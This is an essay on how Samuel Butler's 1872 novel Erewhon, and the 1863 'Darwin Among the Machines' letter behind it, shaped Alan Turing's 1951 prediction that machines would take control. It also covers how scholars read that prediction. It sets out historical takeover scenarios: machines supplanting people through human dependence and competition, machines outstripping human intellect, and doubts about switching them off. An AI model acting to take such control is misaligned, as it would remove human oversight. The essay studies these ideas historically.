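# How Turing, George Dyson and AI Risk Writers Took Up the Machine Takeover Idea in Samuel Butler's Erewhon

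## What does Erewhon say about machines taking control?

*Erewhon*, by the English writer Samuel Butler, is an 1872 satirical novel about an imaginary country. Three of its chapters contain a treatise by a fictional scholar, who argues that machines will one day rule the people who build them. The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned the novel in a 1951 lecture on thinking machines. The historian George Dyson named his 1997 book after the newspaper letter that the chapters grew from. AI risk writers, who argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, now name Butler as a forerunner. Butler almost never speaks in his own voice in these chapters, so what any of these writers took from him depends on who is talking as well as on what the chapters contain.

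Butler (1835–1902) moved to New Zealand in 1859 and spent about five years there, mostly farming sheep in the mountains of Canterbury province. Soon after arriving he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and he began sending letters about Darwin's theory to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of early writing about self-reproducing machines, describe Darwin's book as a great influence on him. In a letter of June 1863, Butler applied the theory to machines. He rewrote and enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865, then again for *Erewhon*, where it became chapters 23 to 25, known together by the title of the first, *The Book of the Machines*.

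### The watch and the museum

In Butler's novel, a nameless young colonist crosses a mountain range into Erewhon, a country no European has seen. Much there is the reverse of Victorian England. The courts imprison people for catching cold, while embezzlers get sympathy and treatment.

Machines enter the story through the narrator's pocket watch. The magistrate who searches him enjoys his tobacco pipe but looks at the watch with hatred. He takes the narrator to the town museum, which is full of broken machinery, including a cylinder and piston, a cracked flywheel, a very old carriage built for iron rails, and some clocks and watches. Everything is several hundred years old. The Erewhonians live roughly as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century, and the narrator guesses that they ran out of coal and iron.

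The narrator is wrong, and he learns the real history in two parts whose dates don't quite agree. Four or five hundred years earlier, Erewhonian engineering was well ahead of Victorian Britain's. Then a professor of hypothetics, the main subject at the country's Colleges of Unreason, wrote a book arguing that the machines were "ultimately destined to supplant the race of man", and persuaded the country. The Erewhonians destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years and forbade new ones. Anyone who broke this law was to be treated like a typhus patient, which in Erewhon means as a serious criminal. The Erewhonians settled on 271 years by haggling, which included several years of argument over whether to spare a mangle, a laundry press that washerwomen liked. They ruled it dangerous and set the cut-off date just early enough to include it.

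Civil war followed between "machinists" and "anti-machinists". It lasted many years and, the narrator is told, halved the population. The anti-machinists won and wiped out all opposition. The Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion had insisted that the anti-machinists use every modern weapon available, and several new ones were invented during the war. By the time the narrator arrives, nobody is angry any more, and scholars collect the wreckage of the machines as English antiquaries collect flint arrowheads.

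No machine in Erewhon rules anyone, revolts or makes a plan. Machine takeover, the passing of control over human affairs from people to machines, exists in the novel only as a forecast in a book, and people kill each other over whether to act on it. The novel leaves open whether the forecast was right, since the Erewhonians got rid of the machines before anyone could find out.

### Whose words are they?

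An antiquary gives the narrator a reprint of the treatise, and the narrator translates parts of it into English. Butler therefore presents the argument through at least two characters, the Erewhonian professor who wrote the treatise and the narrator who translates it. The narrator admits that he knows no technical terms, leaves out several passages as hopelessly obscure, and had to abandon the original when he fled the country. He isn't persuaded by the argument either. He refers to the professor's "reasoning, or unreasoning", and in a footnote he says that he collects anecdotes about the quirks of engines without "believing in the Erewhonian Professor's theory".

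The narrator's scepticism shouldn't be taken for Butler's. The narrator is a figure of fun who believes that the Erewhonians are the lost tribes of Israel, and he ends the book by inviting investors to help him ship them to Queensland's sugar plantations. Butler commented on the chapters in his own name in a preface of June 1872, chiefly to deny that he was laughing at Darwin. The Erewhonian author also quotes his opponents at length before he answers them, so some of the best-known sentences in the treatise are the words of people he despises.

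### The case against the machines

The Erewhonian author begins *The Book of the Machines* with the history of the Earth. Someone ignorant of science who saw the planet when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have denied that anything conscious could ever come from it. "Yet in the course of time consciousness came." The author argues that a new phase of mind might likewise come from another unlikely place, and be as different from ours as an animal's mind is from whatever a plant has. He thinks it is starting in the more advanced machines. He is not reassured that they have little consciousness now, because "a mollusc has not much consciousness" either.

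He then compares how fast machines and living things have changed. He assumes for the sake of argument that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and points to how far machines have come in the last thousand. Machines are creatures "of the last five minutes, so to speak", while plants and animals have hardly changed in the same time, and the world may last another twenty million years. He returns to this point repeatedly and apologises for it. He grants that present machines are harmless ("I fear none of the existing machines"), but he fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He sees no sign that people will keep up (children might one day learn the differential calculus from their nurses, but he doubts it), and he would never rely on "the moral sense of any machine".

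All this shows that conscious machines are possible, but not that they are likely. The author partly recognises this and tries to answer objections in advance. He asks where the line falls between a mechanical act and a conscious one. One of his examples is a plant that closes its petals on a fly but ignores a raindrop. Another is a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall towards the window. He then argues that machines could become conscious whether or not such acts involve consciousness. If they do, the higher machines already have the germs of it. If they don't, and evolution is true, human beings descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way. The only objection he leaves unanswered is that machines seem unable to reproduce.

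In the following chapter, *The Machines*, the Erewhonian writer answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He concedes that nobody will see two steam engines with "the young ones playing about the door of the shed". But he counts any system for producing more of something as a reproductive system, and machines already make most other machines. If a critic replies that people make them do it, he points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of it, and "why not we part of that of the machines?" Another critic objects that machines do not make their own kind, since the machine that makes a thimble is not itself a thimble. He replies that a steam engine is "a city or society" of parts, each made by its own specialised machines, and that one day the arrangement may become much simpler.

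He says the main cause for alarm is that some machines, for the first time, have stomachs of their own. A spade is powered by the bread and meat its user eats, whereas a steam engine burns its own fuel.

Human self-interest drives the process. Animals improve by struggling with one another. Machines can't struggle, so the author says they "have got man to do their struggling for them". A man who backs better machines and scraps worse ones does well, while one who doesn't is "left behind in the race of competition", and perhaps dies. People therefore put labour and thought into making machines "breed always better and better", each for his own advantage. The author writes as if the machines were doing this on purpose ("they serve that they may rule"), but his argument doesn't require the machines to want anything, only that people compete and that each gains by having the better engine. Nor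 does it depend on what he says about potatoes and molluscs.

The author argues that machines could become our masters because we depend on them. He acknowledges the objection that machines exist to serve people and are scrapped when they stop being useful, but answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Without any tools, clothing or knowledge of mechanics, he says, humanity would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few stragglers who would soon be "worse than monkeys". Steam has let the population grow, so giving it up suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without adding any food. He points to the men who spend their lives stoking boilers and digging coal, and asks whether more people already tend machines than tend people. He also wonders whether man might become a parasite on the machines, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

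The next objection is about free will, and it takes up much of the last chapter, *The Machines* concluded. It holds that an engine has no will of its own, whereas its driver can stop whenever he likes. The author denies that the driver can. The driver stops where his masters have told him to, and he obeys them because they give him food and warmth, which the engine needs too. A man, he argues, does whatever his constitution and circumstances make him do, and "Spontaneity is only a term for man's ignorance of the gods." He admits that a machine copes badly with surprises and will sometimes go "from bad to worse like a lunatic", but he thinks this is because machines are still young.

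The treatise only then describes people living as the machines' domestic animals, and it attributes this picture to the complacent. The author himself says that people must either accept a good deal of suffering now or see themselves "gradually superseded by our own creatures". The complacent say that under the second course humans will be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans, and better off for it. They expect machines to treat people well because the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and raise their young. They also say that the change is ten thousand years off, or ten times that, and that most people will accept any arrangement that brings cheaper food and clothing. They mean to reassure when they say there will be no battle because "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", since they think slavery of this kind would be quite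 comfortable.

The author does not show that they are wrong about any of it. He writes, "With those who can argue in this way I have nothing in common." The thought of his race being surpassed horrifies him as much as the thought that his remote ancestors were anything but human, and he says he would lose all self-respect if he believed he had nonhuman ancestors. Yet two chapters earlier he used that possibility as one half of his dilemma. When he asks his country to act, Butler has him rely on disgust and on a reason his own argument has undermined.

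He wants to destroy every improvement in machinery from the last three hundred years, but not all machinery, because people can no longer live without it. He would have preferred five hundred years and warns that anything less than three hundred "will be insufficient". The Erewhonians settled on 271 years.

### The writer who lost

In a serious reply, one Erewhonian wrote that machines are part of the human body, "extra-corporeal limbs", rather than a rival race. He called man a "machinate mammal". Unlike other animals, people have some limbs that are detached from their bodies and scattered around the world. A man digging has a longer forearm with a spade for a hand, an umbrella is an organ for wet weather, and a train is "a seven-leagued foot that five hundred may own at once". On this view, every invention adds to human power, and it makes little sense to ask when machines will overthrow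 people.

The fear that human powers might waste away comes from this second writer, who defended machines, and not from the author of the treatise. He worried that machines would make people more equal in strength and reduce competition, so that weaker people would survive and pass on their weakness. In the end the body might become "purely rudimentary", with nothing left of a man but "soul and mechanism". He also held that the rich, who can hire a special train, are literally more highly developed organisms than the poor. He therefore classed people by horse-power, and this practice continued after he lost the argument. The narrator's teacher recommends the narrator's wealthy future host as worth "at least 500,000 horse-power".

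The narrator does not explain why the theory of limbs lost, reporting only that the other writer "was considered to have the best of it". Nobody in the book refutes the theory. An answer can be drawn from the treatise, which also treats tools as additions to the body. Its writer says that an astronomer must tack the telescope on to his own identity, and is powerless without it. Both men see tools as attached to people, but the treatise's writer regards this as dependence rather than growth. The Erewhonians accepted his more frightening account, then settled the matter by armed force.

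Butler had already argued both sides in two newspaper articles, and the novel's debate is largely between the views he took in them. Taylor and Dorin recount that in "Lucubratio Ebria", published in *The Press* in July 1865, he treated machines as extensions of the human body that help the species develop.

### The letter of 1863

*The Press* printed the earlier of the two articles, *Darwin Among the Machines*, on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". Cambridge University Library keeps a printed copy among Charles Darwin's papers.

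Much of the treatise is already in the letter. Cellarius traces machinery from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and is struck by how slowly plants and animals have developed in comparison. He compares watches with clocks to show that machines may shrink as they advance, a passage the treatise repeats almost word for word. He suggests that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for species, an idea the treatise builds into its argument about competition. He asks what will succeed humanity as the leading kind of being on Earth and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expects people to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The letter does not have the treatise's bee and clover, its dilemma about consciousness, the engine driver's lack of free will or the six weeks to extinction, and there is no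 opponent to answer.

Butler gave some of Cellarius's ideas to other characters in the novel. Cellarius predicts in his own voice that the machines will be kind masters and that people will probably be better off under them. In Erewhon, nine years later, complacent people hold this view, and the Erewhonian author recoils from it. Cellarius also admires the machines, which he says will be "glorious creatures" without jealousy or avarice and with more self-control than people. The Erewhonian author doesn't trust their moral sense at all.

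Cellarius and the Erewhonian author also demand different things. Cellarius says that machine supremacy is "simply a question of time", then abruptly concludes that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". He wants every machine destroyed and humanity returned to its primeval condition. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, the objection proves that people are already slaves. The Erewhonian author accepts the same objection and settles for destroying the last three hundred years of mechanical improvements. Cellarius is writing to the readers of a colonial newspaper and doesn't discuss the harm such a war would do. In the novel, the call is centuries old, a whole country has acted on it, and the narrator can look up how many people died.

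## What did Turing say in 1951, and how much of it comes from Butler?

Turing names Butler in the last sentence of the heretical lecture, after several pages on how to teach a machine. He had been thinking about such machines for years. In 1936 he described a universal machine, an imaginary device that could carry out any calculation given the right instructions. After the Second World War he designed a real computer, the Automatic Computing Engine, for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In 1948 he moved to Manchester University, where engineers had a computer running. He had already told mathematicians, officials or readers of philosophy most of what he says about the future in the lecture, but he had not yet told an audience that the idea of a machine takeover was in *Erewhon*.

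### A machine with a schoolmaster

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, questions a saying that most people accept: "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He can see why, since the machines they know do one narrow job over and over. A mathematical logician knows that other machines are possible, such as one that checks formal proofs, but also knows a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, which implies that any such machine will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could settle. Turing replies that this argument assumes a machine that never makes mistakes. Mathematicians do make them, and he thinks they could not avoid mistakes and still be capable of "sometimes hitting upon an entirely new method". He therefore wants machines that are sometimes wrong.

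Turing claims that people can build machines that closely simulate the behaviour of the human mind, though he admits he can't state this claim exactly. Saying that a machine will produce every true statement sooner or later isn't enough, because a machine that printed all possible statements would do that, and its output would be worthless. People would have to judge the machine by how it reacts. They could recognise a machine with a huge stock of ready-made responses because it would keep repeating the same mistake, so Turing wants one that learns from experience.

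The builder of a learning machine could cheat by choosing lessons that produce a structure he planned in advance. Turing thinks this would be almost as bad as hiding a man inside. To prevent it, he has a good schoolmaster who knows nothing about the machine's insides do all the teaching, by typewriter. The mechanic who built the machine may repair it, or set it back to an earlier state and ask for the lessons again, but he may not teach. The machine has no hands or feet and doesn't eat or smoke, so Turing expects it to spend most of its time on chess, Go and perhaps bridge.

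The machine's memory is a chronological list of everything it has said or heard and every move it has played. It also keeps what Turing calls "indexes of experiences". One index might list words alphabetically with the times at which they came up, and another might list patterns of pieces on a Go board. When the machine has to choose, it looks up the features of the situation, finds what it did in similar situations and how that turned out, and uses those precedents to decide. If the precedents conflict, it can at first follow the majority, and later it might use its indexes to work out a better rule. At a late stage it could also record its own internal states, and so "remember what its thoughts had been".

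To learn from outcomes, the machine needs to know which ones are good. Turing gives the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine would learn to treat other things as good or bad because they had been regularly associated with one key or the other. A sign of the schoolmaster's anger, for example, might make the cane unnecessary.

Turing also wants the machine to carry a tape of random 0s and 1s and use the digits in its choices, so that its lessons don't completely determine how it develops. The tape would help the experimenter too. If he picks ten of the digits himself and the machine does well, about one in 1,024 untouched machines should do at least as well by luck, because each has one chance in 2 to the power of 10 of drawing the same ten digits.

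In Butler's *The Book of the Machines*, by contrast, no single engine learns anything, and machines improve because people build better ones. The treatise comes close to Turing's own field in a passage on calculating machines, or "sum-engines", which do arithmetic faster than people and without making mistakes. The Erewhonian author takes this as a sign of how far machines have already overtaken people. Turing thinks this kind of accuracy is the wrong thing to look for, because he doesn't believe an infallible machine could be intelligent.

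### The last paragraph

Turing then assumes, for the sake of argument, that such machines are possible, and asks what would happen if people built them. He first expects a great deal of opposition unless religious toleration has improved since Galileo, which explains the word "heretical" in his title. He also expects opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

Turing thinks the intellectuals are probably wrong to fear for their jobs, since they would have plenty to do in trying to keep their intelligence up to the machines' standard. This reassurance is odd, because he says in the same sentence that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", so they would be bound to fail.

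In the lecture, Turing gives no argument for "soon" and doesn't suggest that machines will design better machines. He came closer to giving a reason a year earlier in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), where he says that some computer parts work about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But he uses the figure to argue that computers are already fast enough to imitate a person, and doesn't say that they will surpass people.

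Next he says there would be "no question of the machines dying". He doesn't explain why this matters, but his account of memory suggests a reason. A machine that keeps a full record of its life and never dies loses nothing it has learned, while people have to educate each generation from the beginning.

In the last paragraph of the lecture, Turing says the machines could also "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". Earlier in the lecture, the machine needs a human teacher. In 1947 Turing had argued that a machine must have contact with human beings so that it could adapt to their standards.

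Turing ends by saying that "at some stage therefore" people should expect control to pass to the machines, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". He has given reasons for thinking that the machines would become cleverer than people, but being cleverer doesn't by itself put anyone in charge. He doesn't say whether the machines would want control, how they would get it, or why people would let them have it. On these questions he gives the audience only the reference to Butler. He also doesn't say whether a takeover would be bad, and scholars disagree about how seriously he meant the prediction.

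### The pig, the rat and the power switch

Turing spoke about the same prospect on the radio on 15 May 1951, without mentioning Butler. His talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", was the third in a series of five on the BBC's Third Programme, which broadcast serious music, literature and talks. In 1949, such a broadcast typically had around 90,000 listeners (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). In the first talk of the series, the physicist Douglas Hartree had told listeners that computers follow their instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking".

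Turing argued that if a brain is a kind of machine, and if someone could in principle calculate its behaviour, then a large enough computer with the right program could imitate it. He guessed that the computer would need to be at least a hundred times the size of Manchester's. Nobody knew how to write the program, and he compared the task to writing a book about family life on Mars while on a desert island without enough paper. Still, he thought that by the end of the century it would probably be very hard to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's.

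Near the end he turned to people who reject thinking machines because they dislike the idea, and he agreed that parts of it were unpleasant. A machine that thinks might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would feel humbled as a species. Pigs or rats might supersede us too, he added, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years if it happened at all. If machines superseded us, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, which he considered remote but near enough to "give us anxiety".

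In this talk humans may still be in charge but lose their pride, whereas in the heretical lecture they lose control. The two are compatible, since Turing says only "even if we could" about switching the machines off, but he doesn't explain in either why that might fail. The Erewhonian author argues that people depend on their machines too much to switch them off.

The talk and the treatise do share one comparison, between how slowly animals change and how quickly machines do. The Erewhonian author says that plants and animals have hardly changed in the time machines have taken to develop this far, and Turing suggests that the pig might need a few million years to supersede us and the computer only a thousand. But anyone familiar with Darwin could have thought of this comparison, and nothing in the talk shows that Turing took it from Butler.

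Jones could find only one review of the talk, by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*, a BBC weekly. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine, though he said it didn't frighten him. He thought calling a machine's activity thinking was a misuse of the word "think".

### From 1947 to 1950

Turing was already predicting in 1947 that computers would take over the work of the people who ran them. In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, given to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, he divides those people into masters, who write the computer's programs, and servants, who feed it cards, fetch its data and repair it. He says the servants act as the computer's limbs, and he expects mechanical limbs and sense organs to replace them later. The computer will also take over from the masters, since it can carry out any technique that has become routine. He thinks the masters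 may resist by wrapping their work in mystery and making excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish", which he calls "a very real danger". He returns to this idea in 1951, when he describes intellectuals frightened of the machines.

People who feed and mend a machine and serve as its limbs resemble the stokers and miners in *The Book of the Machines*, who spend their lives tending engines. Turing doesn't mention the book in this lecture, though, and his prediction differs from it. The Erewhonians who look forward to life under the machines count on being needed, because somebody must stoke and repair the engines, but Turing's machines get limbs of their own and no longer need the servants.

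In a 1948 report to the National Physical Laboratory, also called *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing listed objections to thinking machines. One was that people don't want to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He thought intellectuals were as unwilling to admit this as anyone else, and had more to lose. He compared it to the thought of another animal species superseding us, and three years later he named the pig and the rat as examples. Another objection was a religious feeling that building such a machine would be a "Promethean irreverence", after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. He called both objections purely emotional and said they didn't need refuting. *The Essential Turing*, Copeland's annotated edition of Turing's papers (2004), traces the two keys to the same report, where Turing describes machines guided by pleasure and pain signals.

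In June 1949 *The Times* asked Turing to respond to Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester brain surgeon who had argued that no machine would count as a mind until it could write a sonnet out of real feeling. Turing said he saw no reason why a machine shouldn't enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms".

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which the philosophy journal *Mind* published in October 1950, contains most of the technical ideas in the heretical lecture. Turing suggests writing a program that imitates a child's mind, then educating it with rewards, punishments and a random element. He had tried this on one small machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He writes that "we may hope" machines will eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields,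 but he doesn't discuss what would happen after that.

The paper also contains the passage in Turing's work that comes closest to Butler's argument. Turing compares designing a child machine to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to heredity, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expects this to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that will fix it. Butler had likewise described people doing for machines what the struggle for life does for animals.

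### What Turing knew of Butler

Turing lists chapters 23, 24 and 25 of *Erewhon*, under the title *The Book of the Machines*, as the first entry in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, although he doesn't discuss Butler in the paper. This is his earliest known reference to the novel in print.

Turing's bibliography dates *Erewhon* to 1865, and the scan of his article as *Mind* printed it has the same year, but the novel came out in 1872. Nobody seems to have explained the mistake. It probably comes from Butler's preface to the later editions, which says that the London version of his letter appeared in 1865. Readers who trust the bibliography may confuse the novel with that 1865 article, but the chapter numbers show that Turing meant the novel.

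Turing's mother, Sara, writes in her 1959 memoir of him that in his late teens he was especially fond of Dickens's *The Pickwick Papers* and of *Erewhon*. She adds that *Erewhon* "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine". She was in a good position to know what he read as a teenager, but her suggestion about the book's influence is a guess, and nothing Turing wrote confirms it.

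Turing later became friends with P. N. Furbank, a Butler scholar whom he eventually made his literary executor. Furbank published a study of Butler, based on a 1946 prize essay, in 1948, and met Turing at the end of that summer. This was too late for him to have influenced the 1947 lecture or, if Sara Turing's memory was right, to have introduced Turing to *Erewhon*. He may have brought Butler back to Turing's mind before the 1950 paper, but no account of a conversation between them about the machine chapters has come to light.

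An opponent may also have prompted Turing to cite Butler. Three days after *The Times* printed Turing's remarks in June 1949, it published a letter from Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, who urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. Otherwise, he wrote, people might, "like Butler's Erewhonians", have to guard themselves against hostile machines. Sixteen months later Butler was in Turing's bibliography. Turing may have seen the letter and decided to claim the book for his own side, but this is conjecture. The documents do establish that he knew the machine chapters by 1950 and had probably read them about twenty years earlier.

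### The two arguments side by side

Turing and the Erewhonian author both expect machines to take control, for largely different reasons.

| | Turing in the heretical lecture | The Erewhonian author |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Once machines can think, they soon overtake people | Machines have developed far faster than any living thing |
| Learning | Each machine learns from a teacher and from its own records | Single machines don't learn; newer ones are better than older ones |
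| Death | Machines don't die | Machines don't tire or sleep |
| Conversation | Machines sharpen one another's wits | Machines may one day have a language as intricate as ours |
| Dependence | Not mentioned | People can't live without machines, so they can't give them up |
| Self-interest | Intellectuals resist machines to protect their jobs | Owners improve machines to beat their rivals |
| Breeding | Not mentioned (the 1950 paper compares the experimenter to natural selection) | People breed better machines, each for his own gain |

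Learning is Turing's clearest addition, and it changes the kind of takeover he can imagine. The Erewhonian author's takeover requires many generations of machines and a whole economy of people to improve them, while Turing's requires a machine that can be taught, after which the machines can largely teach themselves.

Turing's idea that machines would converse is already partly in Butler. The Erewhonian author notes that when one train whistles a warning to another, the second responds only because its driver hears the whistle. He expects that machines will one day do their own hearing and speak a language of their own. Turing adds that machines would get cleverer by talking. Turing also goes further than Butler on death, although the treatise does contrast the tireless machine with the weary man.

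Turing leaves out most of what makes the treatise persuasive, its account of why people would go along with a machine takeover out of self-interest, without anyone having to outwit them. In his lecture, self-interest instead leads people to try to hold the machines back. The opponents he describes are the professors, and he doesn't mention the factory owners.

Turing's phrase "in the way that is mentioned" is fair as a pointer to the outcome. *Erewhon* does contain a forecast that machines will rule, and "mentioned" suits it because nobody in the novel lives to see that happen. Turing's "at some stage" also suits the treatise, which expects control to pass slowly. But "in the way" fits badly if it means by the same process, because the treatise describes a process of dependence and competition, and the lecture has neither. The novel explains how machines get control better than the lecture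 does, but it has nothing about the schoolmasters Turing mentions.

Turing also credits the idea to the novel without saying that it belongs to a fictional professor, that a second Erewhonian writer disputes it, or that the Erewhonians dealt with the danger by destroying their machines. That is reasonable for the last sentence of a short popular talk, but we can't tell from the lecture what Turing thought of the professor's argument, only that he remembered its conclusion.

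### How the lecture reached readers

Nobody has a firm date for the lecture. Copeland describes it as a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service discussion programme made in Manchester, on which a guest spoke and a panel replied. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman, who had taught Turing, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Copeland's source for the programme is his 2001 interview with Peter Hilton, another regular panellist, and he prints the lecture with the BBC's permission.

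Others treat it as an ordinary lecture. The Turing Archive catalogue at King's College, Cambridge, describes it as one "given to '51 Society' at Manchester" in about 1951. On his website, *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges lists it separately from the two BBC broadcasts, the talk of May 1951 and a panel discussion of January 1952. Sara Turing, in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, a chapter of her memoir, calls the May talk his first broadcast, which allows for a later one. Copeland's account is more detailed, and he is probably right that the society was a radio programme, but no recording of Turing's voice is known to exist, and nobody has yet produced a transmission date.

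Sara Turing first published the lecture in her 1959 memoir, with some errors according to Copeland. *Philosophia Mathematica* reprinted it in 1996, in a new feature for documents that were hard to obtain. The copyright line on that printing names P. N. Furbank, who wrote the Butler study, acting for Turing's estate. Copeland published his own text of the lecture in the *Machine Intelligence* series in 1999 and again in *The Essential Turing* in 2004, from a copy marked "Typist's Typescript". King's College has three typescripts, one of which the Turing Archive left out of its 1977 and 1985 catalogues.

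Only one of the small differences between the 1996 and 2004 texts affects the meaning. In the last paragraph, Turing lists what will keep the intellectuals busy. In the 1996 text they will be occupied "in trying, say, to keep one's intelligence up" to the machines' standard. The 2004 text adds another task before this, "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". Copeland notes that someone wrote these words into the typescript by hand, with a note in the margin that they came from Turing's own copy. The stray "say" in the 1996 text may be left over from them. With the words restored, people already have trouble understanding the machines before the machines overtake them. The sentence about Butler is the same in both texts.

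## Was Turing serious when he cited Erewhon?

Scholars disagree about whether Turing was serious in the sentence that ends the heretical lecture. AI risk writers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell quote it as a warning, but several people who know Turing's papers well think he was joking, or partly joking. People had similar doubts about his remarks on machines two years before the lecture. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that he doubted even sonnets could be ruled out for machines, though "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". Two weeks later an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* concluded that he probably "did not mean this to be taken too seriously".

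People who knew Turing remembered him as both joking and earnest. Denis Williams, a fellow mathematician at King's College, Cambridge, wrote that in Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". The logician Robin Gandy, a close friend, remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". But Gandy also said that Turing wrote the paper to persuade people that machines could behave intelligently. Neither man was talking about the heretical lecture, but their accounts make it risky to assume that Turing didn't believe a remark just because it was funny.

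### Gentle mockery

The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing*, dismisses the takeover passages. He introduces the lecture's ending as a vision of the future that is "now hackneyed", says that the May broadcast contains more of the same, and adds, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." He was writing in 2004, when films had been showing rebellious computers for decades. Copeland is judging the idea, which leaves open whether Turing was serious, since people can sincerely believe hackneyed things.

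In *Mocking AI Panic*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2015) argues that Turing was teasing a frightened public. In the 1940s, newspapers had warned that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control" and turn people into "degenerate serfs". Proudfoot hears "gentle mockery" of this panic in Turing's 1951 talks, but with "a serious edge", because he thought people were machines too and seemed to her almost to welcome the prospect of humanity being humbled.

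The newspaper scare gave Turing something to mock, and he surely meant the pig and the rat to be funny. But they come in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, his broadcast of May 1951, after he has finished with what he calls the rational arguments about thinking machines and turned to the irrational ones. Many people, he says, oppose the idea simply because they don't like it, and he describes what they might dislike, including the danger that machines will supersede them. This placement could suggest that he found the fear itself irrational.

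What he calls irrational, though, is opposing the idea of a thinking machine because it is unpleasant. He doesn't say that the danger is imaginary, and he says in his own voice that "this new danger is much closer" than the one from pigs and rats. He then refuses to give his listeners the usual "grain of comfort", a promise that some human trait will always be beyond machines. He comes closest to reassuring them when he hopes that nobody will put much effort into giving machines human bodies, which he thinks would be unpleasant in the way artificial flowers are.

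### Two talks run together

Three years later Proudfoot took a stronger position in *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2018 post for Oxford University Press's blog. She argued that Turing satirised both people who hoped for too much from computers and people who feared them. On her reading, he was mocking the hopeful with his remark about sonnets, and the fearful with his talk of machines that never die and sharpen one another's wits. She wrote that he cited a satirical novel to signal that his words were ironic.

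Here she quotes the words about the pig and the rat, which she says Turing "added". They come from his BBC talk of 15 May, not from the heretical lecture. He never mentions Butler in the BBC talk, so radio listeners did not receive the signal.

The 2015 article also mixes up the talks, and this time the error changes Turing's forecast. Proudfoot quotes his remark that the danger, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come within the next millennium, then continues "And then, he said" and has him expect the machines to take control. The remark about the millennium is from the broadcast, but the takeover is from the lecture, where Turing gives no date and expects machines to overtake people soon after they begin to think. Joining the quotations makes Turing seem to allow a thousand years for a takeover.

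The two talks are easy to confuse because Turing seems to have given both in the same year and on the same subject. Bernardo Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) makes the reverse of Proudfoot's mistake, attributing the lecture's passage about cheating in a machine's education to the broadcast. That error is harmless because Turing held the same view of education in both talks. Proudfoot's matters more because she uses the citation in one talk to determine the tone of the other.

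Her remaining argument is that citing a satire signals irony, and the takeover sentence is now the only support for it. The reference to *Erewhon* may well have been a light way to end a popular talk. But Turing had already listed the machine chapters in *Mind*, in a short bibliography that also includes Bertrand Russell's *A History of Western Philosophy*. Since he didn't discuss Butler there, the bibliography would have been a strange place to signal irony.

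A writer could mention the Erewhonians in earnest, as the monk Illtyd Trethowan did in a 1949 letter to *The Times* urging scientists to disown Turing's programme. A writer can also take an argument in a satire seriously. Someone who cites the war in *Gulliver's Travels* over which end of an egg to break may be serious about how wars begin. Proudfoot says that Turing was "following Butler" in making fun of the fear of machines, but this assumes that Butler was making fun of it.

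### Irony aimed at intellectuals

Gonçalves thinks that Turing was being ironic and also meant what he said, a view he set out in a book and an article in 2023 and has defended since. Gonçalves calls irony Turing's method and compares it with the irony of the philosopher David Hume, who used it to get by in a world that found his ideas shocking. On this reading, Turing fully believed that people could build thinking machines, and he was laughing at intellectuals who denied it to protect their own position.

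There is good evidence that Turing had such people in mind. In November 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and the director of the laboratory where Turing worked, wrote to *The Times* that the new machines would "in no way replace thought". Three months later Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the computer's masters might protect their jobs with gibberish. In his 1983 biography, Hodges connects this remark, which he calls tactless, with Darwin's letter. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, adds that the physicist Douglas Hartree had also tried to reassure the public by saying that computers would automate labour but not thought. Gonçalves concludes that Turing wanted automation to affect everyone equally and objected to a future in which it kept displacing lower-class workers.

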